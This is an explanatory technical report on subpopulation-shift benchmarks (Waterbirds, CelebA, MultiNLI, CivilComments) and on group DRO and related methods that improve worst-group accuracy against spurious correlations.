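# Subpopulation shift benchmarks and methods for group robustness against spurious correlations

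## Groups, shortcuts and worst-group accuracy

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a species to a photograph or "toxic" to an online comment. Machine learning builds one by adjusting a model's parameters until its outputs match the labels in a large collection of examples. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of new examples it labels correctly. Because accuracy is an average over all examples, a classifier can mislabel every input of a rare kind that makes up 1% of the data and still score 99%.

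Such a failure causes more errors when the rare kind becomes common. In *subpopulation shift*, the proportions of groups in the data change between training and use, while the examples within each group look the same. Much of the work since 2019 concerns failures caused by a *spurious attribute*, a property that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The standard example is the background of a bird photograph. Gulls and ducks mostly appear in front of water, so the background predicts the type of bird fairly well, but it is misleading when a gull is photographed in a wood. A decision rule that relies on the background is a *shortcut*. The bird itself is the *core feature*, which determines the label regardless of the background.

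### Standard training

To train a classifier, researchers divide the labelled data into three parts. They fit the parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to choose *hyperparameters*, which are settings that fitting doesn't determine, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) or when to stop training. Choosing hyperparameters by a score on the validation set is called *model selection*. Researchers use the test set only at the end, to compute the score they report in the paper. In the simplest case, all three sets are random samples from one pool.

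Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its label, ERM looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. Every example has the same weight, whatever group it comes from. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures, 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Those 56 make up 1.2% of the terms in the sum, so a model can be wrong about all of them at little cost to the average.

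Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured the gap between average and worst-group accuracy in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network at the time, on Waterbirds with ERM. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four groups, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. For BERT, a language model, on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%. All these models had fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples even in their worst group, so the gap could not be detected from training accuracy.

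### Why the worst mixture is the worst group

In these benchmarks a group is usually one combination of a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$. Two types of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Let $P_g$ stand for the distribution of examples within group $g$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat the training data and the data met in use as two mixtures of the same ingredients:

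$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g.$$

The weights in each mixture are non-negative and add up to one. A developer with group labels can find the $\alpha_g$ by counting. The $\beta_g$ are unknown, and a cautious developer will want a model that does well under the least favourable choice of them. With $L_g(f)$ for the expected loss of the model on group $g$, the aim becomes

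$$\min_f \; \max_{\beta} \; \sum_g \beta_g L_g(f).$$

There are infinitely many mixtures to guard against, but the inner problem is easy. For any fixed model the $L_g(f)$ are just a handful of numbers, one per group, and the sum is a weighted average of them. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term. It equals that term when all the weight sits there. So

$$\max_{\beta} \sum_g \beta_g L_g(f) = \max_g L_g(f).$$

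Sagawa and colleagues reach the same result from linear programming. The sum is linear in $\beta$, so it has its maximum at a corner of the set of possible weightings, and each corner gives all the weight to a single group.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM and found test errors of 0.7% for landbirds on land, 3.7% for waterbirds on water, 26.7% for landbirds on water and 27.4% for waterbirds on land. Any mixture of these four groups gives an error between 0.7% and 27.4%, with the highest error when every image shows a waterbird on land.

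*Worst-group accuracy* is this idea with accuracy in place of loss:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_g \text{Acc}_g(f),$$

where $\text{Acc}_g(f)$ is the accuracy of the model on group $g$. For the model of Liu and colleagues it is 72.6%. The definition has lasted: *HSFM* (2026), on a recent training method, has the same four Waterbirds groups and the same minimum.

Because of this equality, the developer does not need to predict how the group proportions will change. However, someone must define the groups beforehand, and each $P_g$ must stay the same. If the new pictures of gulls in woods also come from a worse camera, then $P_g$ has changed and the old worst-group figure is no longer a guarantee. At test time, the classifier receives only the picture, not its group.

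The term "subpopulation shift" is also used by Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, to mean testing on subpopulations absent from the training data, such as new breeds of dog for a dog classifier. Under the mixture definition, by contrast, every test group occurs in training, if only rarely. Yang and colleagues treat testing on absent subpopulations as one of several further types of shift.

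### The four standard datasets

Most comparisons of methods use the same four datasets, two of images and two of text. The group counts below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), with one correction. The paper lists 2,225 landbird images per background in the Waterbirds test set, which leaves the total 60 short of the 5,794 that Yang and colleagues give. This report uses 2,255 instead, which matches that total if landbirds are split evenly between the two backgrounds.

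| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| | landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| | waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| | blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
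| | blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 22,814 | 34,597 |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 4,634 | 6,655 |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 26,949 | 40,496 |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 613 | 886 |
| | neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| | neutral, negation | 1,992 | 797 | 1,148 |
| CivilComments | non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 25,159 | 74,780 |
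| | non-toxic, identity | 90,337 | 14,966 | 43,778 |
| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 2,111 | 6,455 |
| | toxic, identity | 17,784 | 2,944 | 8,769 |

**Waterbirds** is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made for their 2019 paper by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of each type of bird on the matching background. LaBonte and colleagues note that some of the birds are mislabeled.

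A widely read table mislabels these groups. Sagawa and colleagues report that the smallest group is 56 images of waterbirds on land, and the counts above fit their recipe, since 1,057 of 1,113 waterbirds (95%) are on water. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) print the same four numbers in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, but swap "land" and "water" for both birds and backgrounds. Their table therefore lists the 56 images as landbirds on water and makes landbirds look like the rarer class, though they are 77% of the training set.

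Suppose a classifier uses only the background, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land. On the training mixture, it correctly classifies 3,498 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds, or 4,555 of 4,795 images (95.0%). Its accuracy is 0% on both landbirds over water and waterbirds over land, but anyone who looked only at the average would think it a decent classifier.

The same classifier scores 50% on the test images taken as they come, because Sagawa and colleagues divided each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets. They did so to have enough pictures of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on. But this leaves the test set with a different mixture from the training set, and a plain average over it would no longer describe performance on data like the training data. So they compute the accuracy on each test group separately and then average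 with the training proportions as weights:

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g(f),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of *training* images in group $g$. The background-only classifier gets its 95.0% back. The choice matters for real models too. Liu and colleagues report an average of 97.3% for their ERM model, and their four group accuracies reproduce that figure under the training weights. The share of test images that the model labels correctly works out at about 85.9%. A reader who compares "average accuracy" on Waterbirds across papers should find out first which of the two it is. The other three datasets need no such adjustment, since their test sets have roughly the training mixture.

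According to Sagawa and colleagues, validation data in a typical application would also be as skewed as the training data rather than evenly divided, which would make tuning by worst-group accuracy noisier. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a version of Waterbirds with a skewed validation set. The set has the usual 1,199 images, but only 13 show waterbirds on land, so a single image changes the accuracy on that group by almost 8 percentage points.

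**CelebA** is a 2015 collection of celebrity photographs with annotated traits. Sagawa and colleagues turned it into a test of group robustness by making blond hair the label and gender the spurious attribute. Blond women outnumber blond men in the training set by 16 to 1. Liu and colleagues report that a model trained with ERM identifies 89.1% of the blond women in the test set as blond, but only 47.2% of the blond men. Liu and colleagues also count non-blond women as a minority group because the correlation fails there, although these 71,629 women are the largest of the four groups and only blond men are a minority in the ordinary sense. The test set has just 180 blond men, so sampling error alone is considerable. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.3 points for their best worst-group result on CelebA, 88.9%.

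**MultiNLI** consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The paid writers often created contradictions by adding a negation, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became a spurious attribute. In the training data, 76% of pairs with one of these words in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 30% of other pairs. The official test labels are not public, and the online leaderboard, the only source of test scores, does not report accuracy by group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the public data and re-split it into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing.

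MultiNLI also shows that the smallest group is not always the worst group. Entailments with a negation are the rarest, but the ERM model of Liu and colleagues classifies 80.4% of them correctly. Its worst group is neutral pairs with a negation, at 67.9%. It also has lower accuracy on contradictions without a negation (77.0%) than on the rarest group, even though the training set contains 57,498 of these contradictions. The worst group depends on the model and can be identified only by evaluating the model.

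**CivilComments** contains comments on online articles. The Civil Comments platform closed in 2017 and released its archive of about 1.8 million comments, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). At least ten annotators rated each comment for toxicity, and for some 450,000 comments annotators also marked which identities, such as a gender or a religion, the text mentions. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions an identity, regardless of the author's own. In the training set, 16.4% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others.

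The version of CivilComments researchers use comes from WILDS, a suite of ten datasets. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled the suite because most earlier benchmarks, including Waterbirds, had artificial shifts. It includes tissue slides from different hospitals and satellite images from different regions. In nine of the ten datasets, some or all of the test data come from sources absent from the training data, a problem known as domain generalization. CivilComments is the only pure case of subpopulation shift.

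Koh and colleagues score CivilComments over sixteen groups, one for each pairing of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White) with the two labels. Splitting by label reveals when a classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about one identity and misses abuse aimed at another, even if its accuracy is the same for both. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and comments that mention none belong to no group. With DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, ERM reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group.

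Papers divide CivilComments into groups in two ways. The table above uses the coarse version, which has four groups and a single yes-or-no attribute for whether a comment mentions any identity. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses sixteen groups, as do Liu and colleagues in *Just Train Twice*. LaBonte and colleagues use four, and they leave the CivilComments result of *Just Train Twice* out of their comparison because worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable.

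The counts also show that the four spurious attributes differ considerably in strength. On Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the background gets 95.0% accuracy, against 76.8% for one that always answers "landbird". On CelebA, gender alone gives no gain because most women in the data are not blond either. The best guess is therefore "not blond" for everybody, which is right 85.1% of the time. Identity mentions alone give no gain on CivilComments either, since "non-toxic" is the best guess with or without one. On MultiNLI, only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation, and the best rule based on negation alone gets 38.1%, against 33.4% for a constant answer. A model could therefore plausibly use the shortcut in place of the core feature on Waterbirds. On the other three datasets, the attribute can only influence a decision that rests mostly on other features, though the blond men in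 CelebA show how large that influence can be.

### Who has the group labels

Researchers need group labels on the test set to report worst-group accuracy, and methods differ in how many more group labels they require. These labels cost money. For CivilComments, as Liu and colleagues point out, somebody has to read each comment and mark every identity in it. Researchers also have to think of an attribute before they can label it.

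Yang and colleagues distinguish three settings by which data have group labels. In the first, both the training and validation data have them, and a method can use them directly in the loss, as group DRO does by minimising the loss on the worst group. In the second, only the validation data have them. *Just Train Twice*, for example, trains without group labels and then picks its hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which is two to ten times smaller than the training set in the standard datasets. In the third, neither has group labels, so a developer can balance or compare only the classes. The closest available substitute for worst-group accuracy is then *worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. Yang and colleagues consider this third setting the hardest and most realistic, and they report their main results under it.

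Papers in 2026 still sort methods this way. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) has a column for group labels in its results table, with separate entries for training and validation. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares its method with baselines from three tiers of supervision, still using ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA. Its middle tier includes both *Just Train Twice* and deep feature reweighting, although they use the validation labels quite differently. *Just Train Twice* uses them only to choose between finished models, whereas deep feature reweighting trains the network's last layer on half of the labelled validation set.

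ERM's loss contains no group labels, but Liu and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues both chose their ERM models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which puts those baselines in the middle setting. Sagawa and colleagues trained theirs to convergence with standard settings. With a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues, 72.6% for Liu and colleagues, and 85.5% for Idrissi and colleagues. Group labels may not account for the whole difference, since Idrissi and colleagues also tried fifty random combinations of hyperparameters, including batch size, while Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and regularisation strength.

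## Group DRO: training on the worst-off group

Researchers compute worst-group accuracy after training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) focuses on the worst group during training, by minimising that group's loss instead of the average loss.

Group DRO is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which chooses a model for its performance on the worst distribution in some set. Much earlier work used the set of all distributions within a certain distance of the training data. According to Sagawa and colleagues, a large set of this kind includes implausible distributions, and preparing for them makes the model too pessimistic. Their 2019 paper allowed only mixtures of predefined groups, as two earlier papers had done for changes in label frequencies and in data sources. It added a study of networks large enough to fit every training example and a training algorithm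 with a convergence guarantee.

Since the worst mixture is always a single group, the objective is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \,\in\, g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $n_g$ for the number of training examples in group $g$. Each group enters through its own average, so a high loss on the 56 waterbirds on land matters as much as a high loss on the 3,498 landbirds on land.

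### One step of the algorithm

The obvious procedure is to compute the loss of every group, train on the worst one, and repeat. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, introduces group DRO in this simplified form. An earlier algorithm did pick the worst group at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group and shift the weights gradually. The weights start out equal and always add up to one. Each step has four parts:

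1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw a training example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Raise the weight of that group: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; (x,y)))$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Update the model: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; (x,y))$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the group weights and the model change, respectively. Suppose there are four groups with weight 0.25 each, the example drawn has a loss of 2.0, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. The weight of the example's group becomes $0.25 \times e^{0.2} \approx 0.305$. Dividing all four weights by their new sum, 1.055, gives that group a weight of 0.289 and the others 0.237 each. The model then takes a gradient step on the example, scaled by 0.289.

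A single step changes the group weights only slightly, but the changes compound. If one group's loss stayed at 2.0 and the other three groups' losses stayed at 0.5, the first group would have 87% of the weight after 20 draws from each group. In a normal run, the loss on the heavily weighted group falls as the model trains, and weight moves to whichever group now has a higher loss.

The procedure amounts to a two-player game over the weighted sum $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, where $L_g$ is the loss on group $g$. Updates to the model parameters $\theta$ decrease the sum, while updates to the weights $q_g$ increase it. The derivative of the sum with respect to $q_g$ is $L_g$, so each weight's update depends on its group's loss. Multiplying each weight by an exponential, rather than adding to it, keeps it positive. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use batches of examples, and they report that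 training takes less than 5% longer than ERM for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data).

### The convergence guarantee

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm works when the loss is convex in the parameters, meaning that the graph of the loss never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. The guarantee covers the average of the parameters over all $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group loss of this averaged model exceeds the best achievable. Then

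$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le m\sqrt{\frac{40\,(R^2 G^2 + M^2 \log m)}{T}},$$

where $m$ is the number of groups and the constants $R$, $G$ and $M$ bound the size of the parameters, the steepness of the loss and the loss itself. Halving the error takes four times as many steps. With four groups and all three constants equal to one, a million steps bring the bound down to about 0.04.

The factor $m$ in front comes from sampling groups uniformly. Each group is drawn in only one step out of $m$ on average, so the proof scales every observed loss and gradient up by $m$, which makes them noisy estimates. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, instead draw groups according to the weights $q$, so the model's gradient needs no scaling. The number of steps needed for a given error then grows with $m \log m$ rather than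 $m^2 \log m$. A different weight update also removes the logarithm, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this result by more than a constant factor.

Theorists have since looked for cases that are easier than the worst one. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization via a Novel Notion* (2024) shows that when only a few groups are hard at the same time, the amount of data needed depends mainly on those few. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, let the number of examples vary from round to round and keep the $m \log m$ growth. For smooth convex problems, *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) computes a trial point at each step and then corrects the move with the gradient found there, so the error shrinks in proportion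 to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

These results have limited bearing on image and text classifiers. With four groups, the improvement by Soma and colleagues cuts the number of steps by a factor of about four. More importantly, neural networks do not have convex losses. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves a guarantee for a non-convex model, but only for a single neuron. Training also reuses examples from a finite set, so such guarantees cover the worst-group loss on the training data, which may be far below the worst-group loss on new data.

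### Why a perfect fit removes the advantage

An overparameterised model, one large enough to fit every training example, can bring the loss on each example close to zero. The average loss and the loss of every group are then also close to zero, so the model is almost optimal for both ERM and group DRO. The group DRO objective therefore gives no reason to prefer one perfect fit to another. Errors on the rare group come from the *generalisation gap*, the difference between performance on training data and on new data, which neither objective measures.

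Sagawa and colleagues tested this by using group DRO to train the same networks as in their ERM experiments. They then repeated the comparison with two kinds of regularisation, which keep a model from fitting the training data perfectly. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Setting | ERM, worst group, training | ERM, worst group, test | Group DRO, worst group, training | Group DRO, worst group, test |
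|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| | strong penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| | early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| | strong penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| | early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| | early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

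With standard settings, group DRO gains nothing on CelebA and 0.7 points on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it brings no improvement with these settings, but in their own Waterbirds experiment it gains 16.9 points, far more than sampling error on a test group of 642 images could produce. Two networks can fit the same training data perfectly and still differ on new images, and the paper does not explain why group DRO produced the better one on Waterbirds.

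Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, give a proof for simpler models. It covers every method that trains on a weighted sum of the example losses, whether the weights stay fixed or change as in group DRO. Take a linear model with squared loss, whose output for input $x_i$ is the inner product $\langle\theta, x_i\rangle$. Each training step is

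$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i} q_i^{(t)}\, x_i \left(\langle \theta^{(t)}, x_i\rangle - y_i\right).$$

Every step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights $q_i^{(t)}$ change only the multiples, so the parameters always move by a combination of the inputs. If there are more parameters than examples and no input is a combination of the others, exactly one point reachable in this way fits all the labels. Every method whose training loss goes to zero therefore ends at that point, and the weights affect only the path the parameters take to it. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, where ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all arrived at the same parameters.

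With the logistic loss, common in classification, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the classifier with the largest margin (the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example), however the examples are weighted. Zhai and colleagues extend the squared-loss result to very wide neural networks, where the difference between the outputs of the reweighted and ERM models vanishes as the width grows. *Contextures* (2025) restates the finding that reweighting can't improve on ERM because the two produce nearly the same model.

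The proof requires very long training and every weight to converge to a positive value. It also requires a linear model or an extremely wide network, and a pretrained ResNet-50 is neither. The theorem is therefore consistent with the tie on CelebA but does not rule out the gain on Waterbirds.

### What regularisation changes

A common form of regularisation adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which discourages large parameters. The usual $\lambda$ for a ResNet-50 is 0.0001, but Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Neither ERM nor group DRO could then fit all the training data. ERM made its errors in the rare group, where they added least to the average loss, and its worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. Group DRO kept its worst-group training accuracy at 97.5%, and its worst-group test accuracy rose to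 84.6%. The strong penalty therefore helps the worst group only in combination with the group DRO objective.

Early stopping has a similar effect. Sagawa and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 for one epoch, rather than 300 on Waterbirds or 50 on CelebA, and BERT for three epochs rather than 20. Group DRO then reached worst-group accuracies of 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. After one epoch on Waterbirds, the ERM model had an average accuracy of 93.8% but only 6.7% on the worst group. A classifier that uses only the background would get 95.0% and 0%, which suggests that the network learns the background first and the rarer birds later. On MultiNLI only early stopping helped, as none of the seven penalty strengths that Sagawa and colleagues tried for BERT improved worst-group accuracy.

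Zhai and colleagues derive a compatible theoretical result. If a regularised wide network still gets its training loss below a small $\epsilon$, then under squared loss its outputs differ from those of plain ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. A penalty therefore has to worsen the fit to the training data noticeably before reweighting can make a difference. On the six digits, all three methods reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1 but different ones with a penalty of 10.

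### An allowance for small groups

Even with a strong penalty, the generalisation gap varies between groups. In the regularised group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Equal training losses therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an allowance to each group's loss:

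$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\},$$

where $\hat L_g$ is the training loss of group $g$ and $C$ is a hyperparameter. Statistical bounds on generalisation gaps often shrink with the square root of the number of examples, hence the form. In ERM the allowance would have no effect, since it would only add a constant to the average.

On Waterbirds, $C = 2$ gave the best worst-group validation accuracy. The allowance is then $2/\sqrt{56} \approx 0.27$ for waterbirds on land and $2/\sqrt{3498} \approx 0.03$ for landbirds on land, so the two groups count as equally bad when the training loss on waterbirds on land is 0.23 lower. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting worst-group errors by more than a third, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C = 4$, the correction was too large and performance on the large groups fell.

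On CelebA the adjustment added only 1.1 points, from 86.7% to 87.8%. Sagawa and colleagues note that the gaps there already varied less between groups. The groups are also much larger, so the same $C$ of 2 would give the smallest group, 1,387 blond men, an allowance of 0.05.

### Moving weights against fixed weights

A simpler remedy is to give rare groups more weight and keep the weights fixed throughout training. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with such *upweighting*, which they implemented by sampling from each group equally often so that every group had the same total weight. They searched over the same penalty strengths and stopping points for all methods and used the validation set to choose among the results. Accuracies are in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

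| Dataset | Accuracy | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | worst group | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| | average | 97.0 (0.2) | 95.1 (0.3) | 93.5 (0.3) |
| CelebA | worst group | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| | average | 94.9 (0.2) | 92.9 (0.2) | 92.9 (0.2) |
| MultiNLI | worst group | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |
| | average | 82.8 (0.1) | 81.2 (0.1) | 81.4 (0.1) |

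On the two image datasets, upweighting achieves most of the gain. The remaining differences of 3.4 and 5.6 points are only about 2 and 1.5 standard deviations, respectively, and those standard deviations reflect the size of the test groups, not the variation between training runs. Group DRO could use the group-size adjustment on these datasets, but upweighting could not. Without the adjustment, group DRO reached 84.6% and 86.0% on Waterbirds, both below the 88.0% for upweighting, although those models used fixed settings rather than settings chosen by a search. Group DRO's lead on Waterbirds may therefore come from the adjustment rather than the moving weights.

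MultiNLI gives much better evidence for changing group weights during training. Group DRO beat upweighting by 12.9 points there even without adjustment, while upweighting did slightly worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that upweighting overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. The group counts make this plausible, since balancing the groups requires each entailment with a negation to count about 44 times as much as one without. Yet the ERM results of Liu and colleagues showed that entailments with a negation are not the hardest group. Group DRO sets weights by loss rather than group size, so it can lower the weight of a rare group that the model has learned.

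Better-chosen fixed weights might have done as well. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses suitable fixed weights always exist. Write $h(\theta, Q)$ for the expected loss of the model $\theta$ under the distribution $Q$. This function is convex in $\theta$ and linear in $Q$. If the sets of allowed models and distributions are also convex, closed and bounded, a standard minimax theorem applies: minimising over $\theta$ the maximum over $Q$ gives the same value as maximising over $Q$ the minimum over $\theta$. It follows that there is a pair $(\theta^*, Q^*)$ with

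$$\max_{Q} h(\theta^*, Q) = h(\theta^*, Q^*) = \min_\theta h(\theta, Q^*).$$

The first equality means that $Q^*$ is the worst distribution for the DRO solution $\theta^*$. By the second, $\theta^*$ also minimises the ordinary average loss under $Q^*$. A developer who knew $Q^*$ could therefore weight the data accordingly and run ERM. (If several models minimise that weighted loss, the theorem says only that $\theta^*$ is one of them.)

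Suppose two groups have losses $\theta^2$ and $4(1-\theta)^2$. Equal weights lead to $\theta = 0.8$ and losses of 0.64 and 0.16. Weights of $2/3$ and $1/3$ lead to $\theta = 2/3$, where both losses are 0.44, the lowest possible worst case. The group sizes don't determine these weights, so finding them requires solving the DRO problem.

For non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. At $\theta_1$ the model does well on the first point but has a loss of 1.0 on the second, and at $\theta_2$ the reverse is true. At the DRO solution, $\theta^*$, the worst loss is 0.6. Suppose that the loss at $\theta^*$ is 0.6 on both points and that the good losses at $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are zero. The weighted loss at $\theta^*$ is then 0.6 for any weights that add up to one. If the first point has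 at least half the weight, the weighted loss at $\theta_1$ is at most 0.5, and otherwise the weighted loss at $\theta_2$ is below 0.5. So for any weights, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$ has a lower weighted loss than $\theta^*$, even though the worst loss at both is 1.0. This could not happen with convex losses, because the two losses at any point between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ would add up to at most 1.0 and could not both be 0.6.

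The counterexample concerns which model is optimal under each objective. It doesn't prove that the group DRO algorithm finds $\theta^*$ in a neural network, since the convergence guarantee also assumes convex losses. The main practical evidence for changing the group weights during training is the MultiNLI result.

### When the losses are not comparable

Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, but a group can have a high loss without needing more training. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) studied multilingual speech recognition in *CTC-DRO*, with each language as a group. The usual loss in this field, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), grows with the length of the recording. Spanish had many long recordings in their data, so group DRO gave it a large weight although it was among the languages the model recognised best. A language with noisier recordings may also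 have a loss that training cannot remove, and its weight then keeps growing until the other languages have almost none.

Bartelds and colleagues compared the methods in 14 settings, with two pretrained speech models and seven collections of training data. Group DRO increased the error rate on the worst language in seven of them and the average error rate in all 14. In the run they examined, the weights swung between values near 0 and near 1. Their own method, CTC-DRO, matches the total length of audio in each batch and changes the weight update to

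$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta_q L_g}{q_g + \alpha}\right),$$

again followed by division by the sum. Because of the division by $q_g + \alpha$, a group that already has a large weight gains more slowly. If the losses stay constant, the weights settle where $q_g + \alpha$ is proportional to the loss. With losses of 2, 1, 1 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, they settle at 0.46 for the first group and 0.18 for each of the others, whereas the original update would push the first weight towards 1. CTC-DRO had the lowest worst-language error in all 14 settings and cut it by up to 47.1% relative to ordinary training. Bartelds and colleagues tuned the learning rate for ordinary training and reused it for both DRO methods, so separate tuning might have helped group DRO somewhat.

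Other revisions also aim for steadier weights. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) reports that choosing the group weights that maximise the objective at each step makes them oscillate when the group losses fluctuate. Its method sets the weights using error rates and uses the usual loss only to train the model. *STaR-DRO* (2026) averages the losses over time and gives extra emphasis only to groups whose weight exceeds an equal share, so easier groups keep a neutral weight instead of losing influence. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) and *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) instead change the objective to allow for shifts within each group.

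### The price in average accuracy and labels

In the comparison with tuned settings, group DRO lowered average accuracy relative to ERM by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the error rate on data like the training data more than doubled, from 3.0% to 6.5%. A developer who expects the group proportions to stay the same would be better off with ERM. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found a worse trade-off on the symmetric version of the Squares dataset. ERM misclassified nearly all examples from the minority groups. Group DRO classified about half of them correctly, but it was less confident and less accurate than ERM on the majority groups.

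How much group DRO helps also depends on the ERM baseline. On Waterbirds, it gained 27.7 points over an ERM model that scored 63.7%, but the gain would be only about six points over the ERM model of Idrissi and colleagues, which scored 85.5%.

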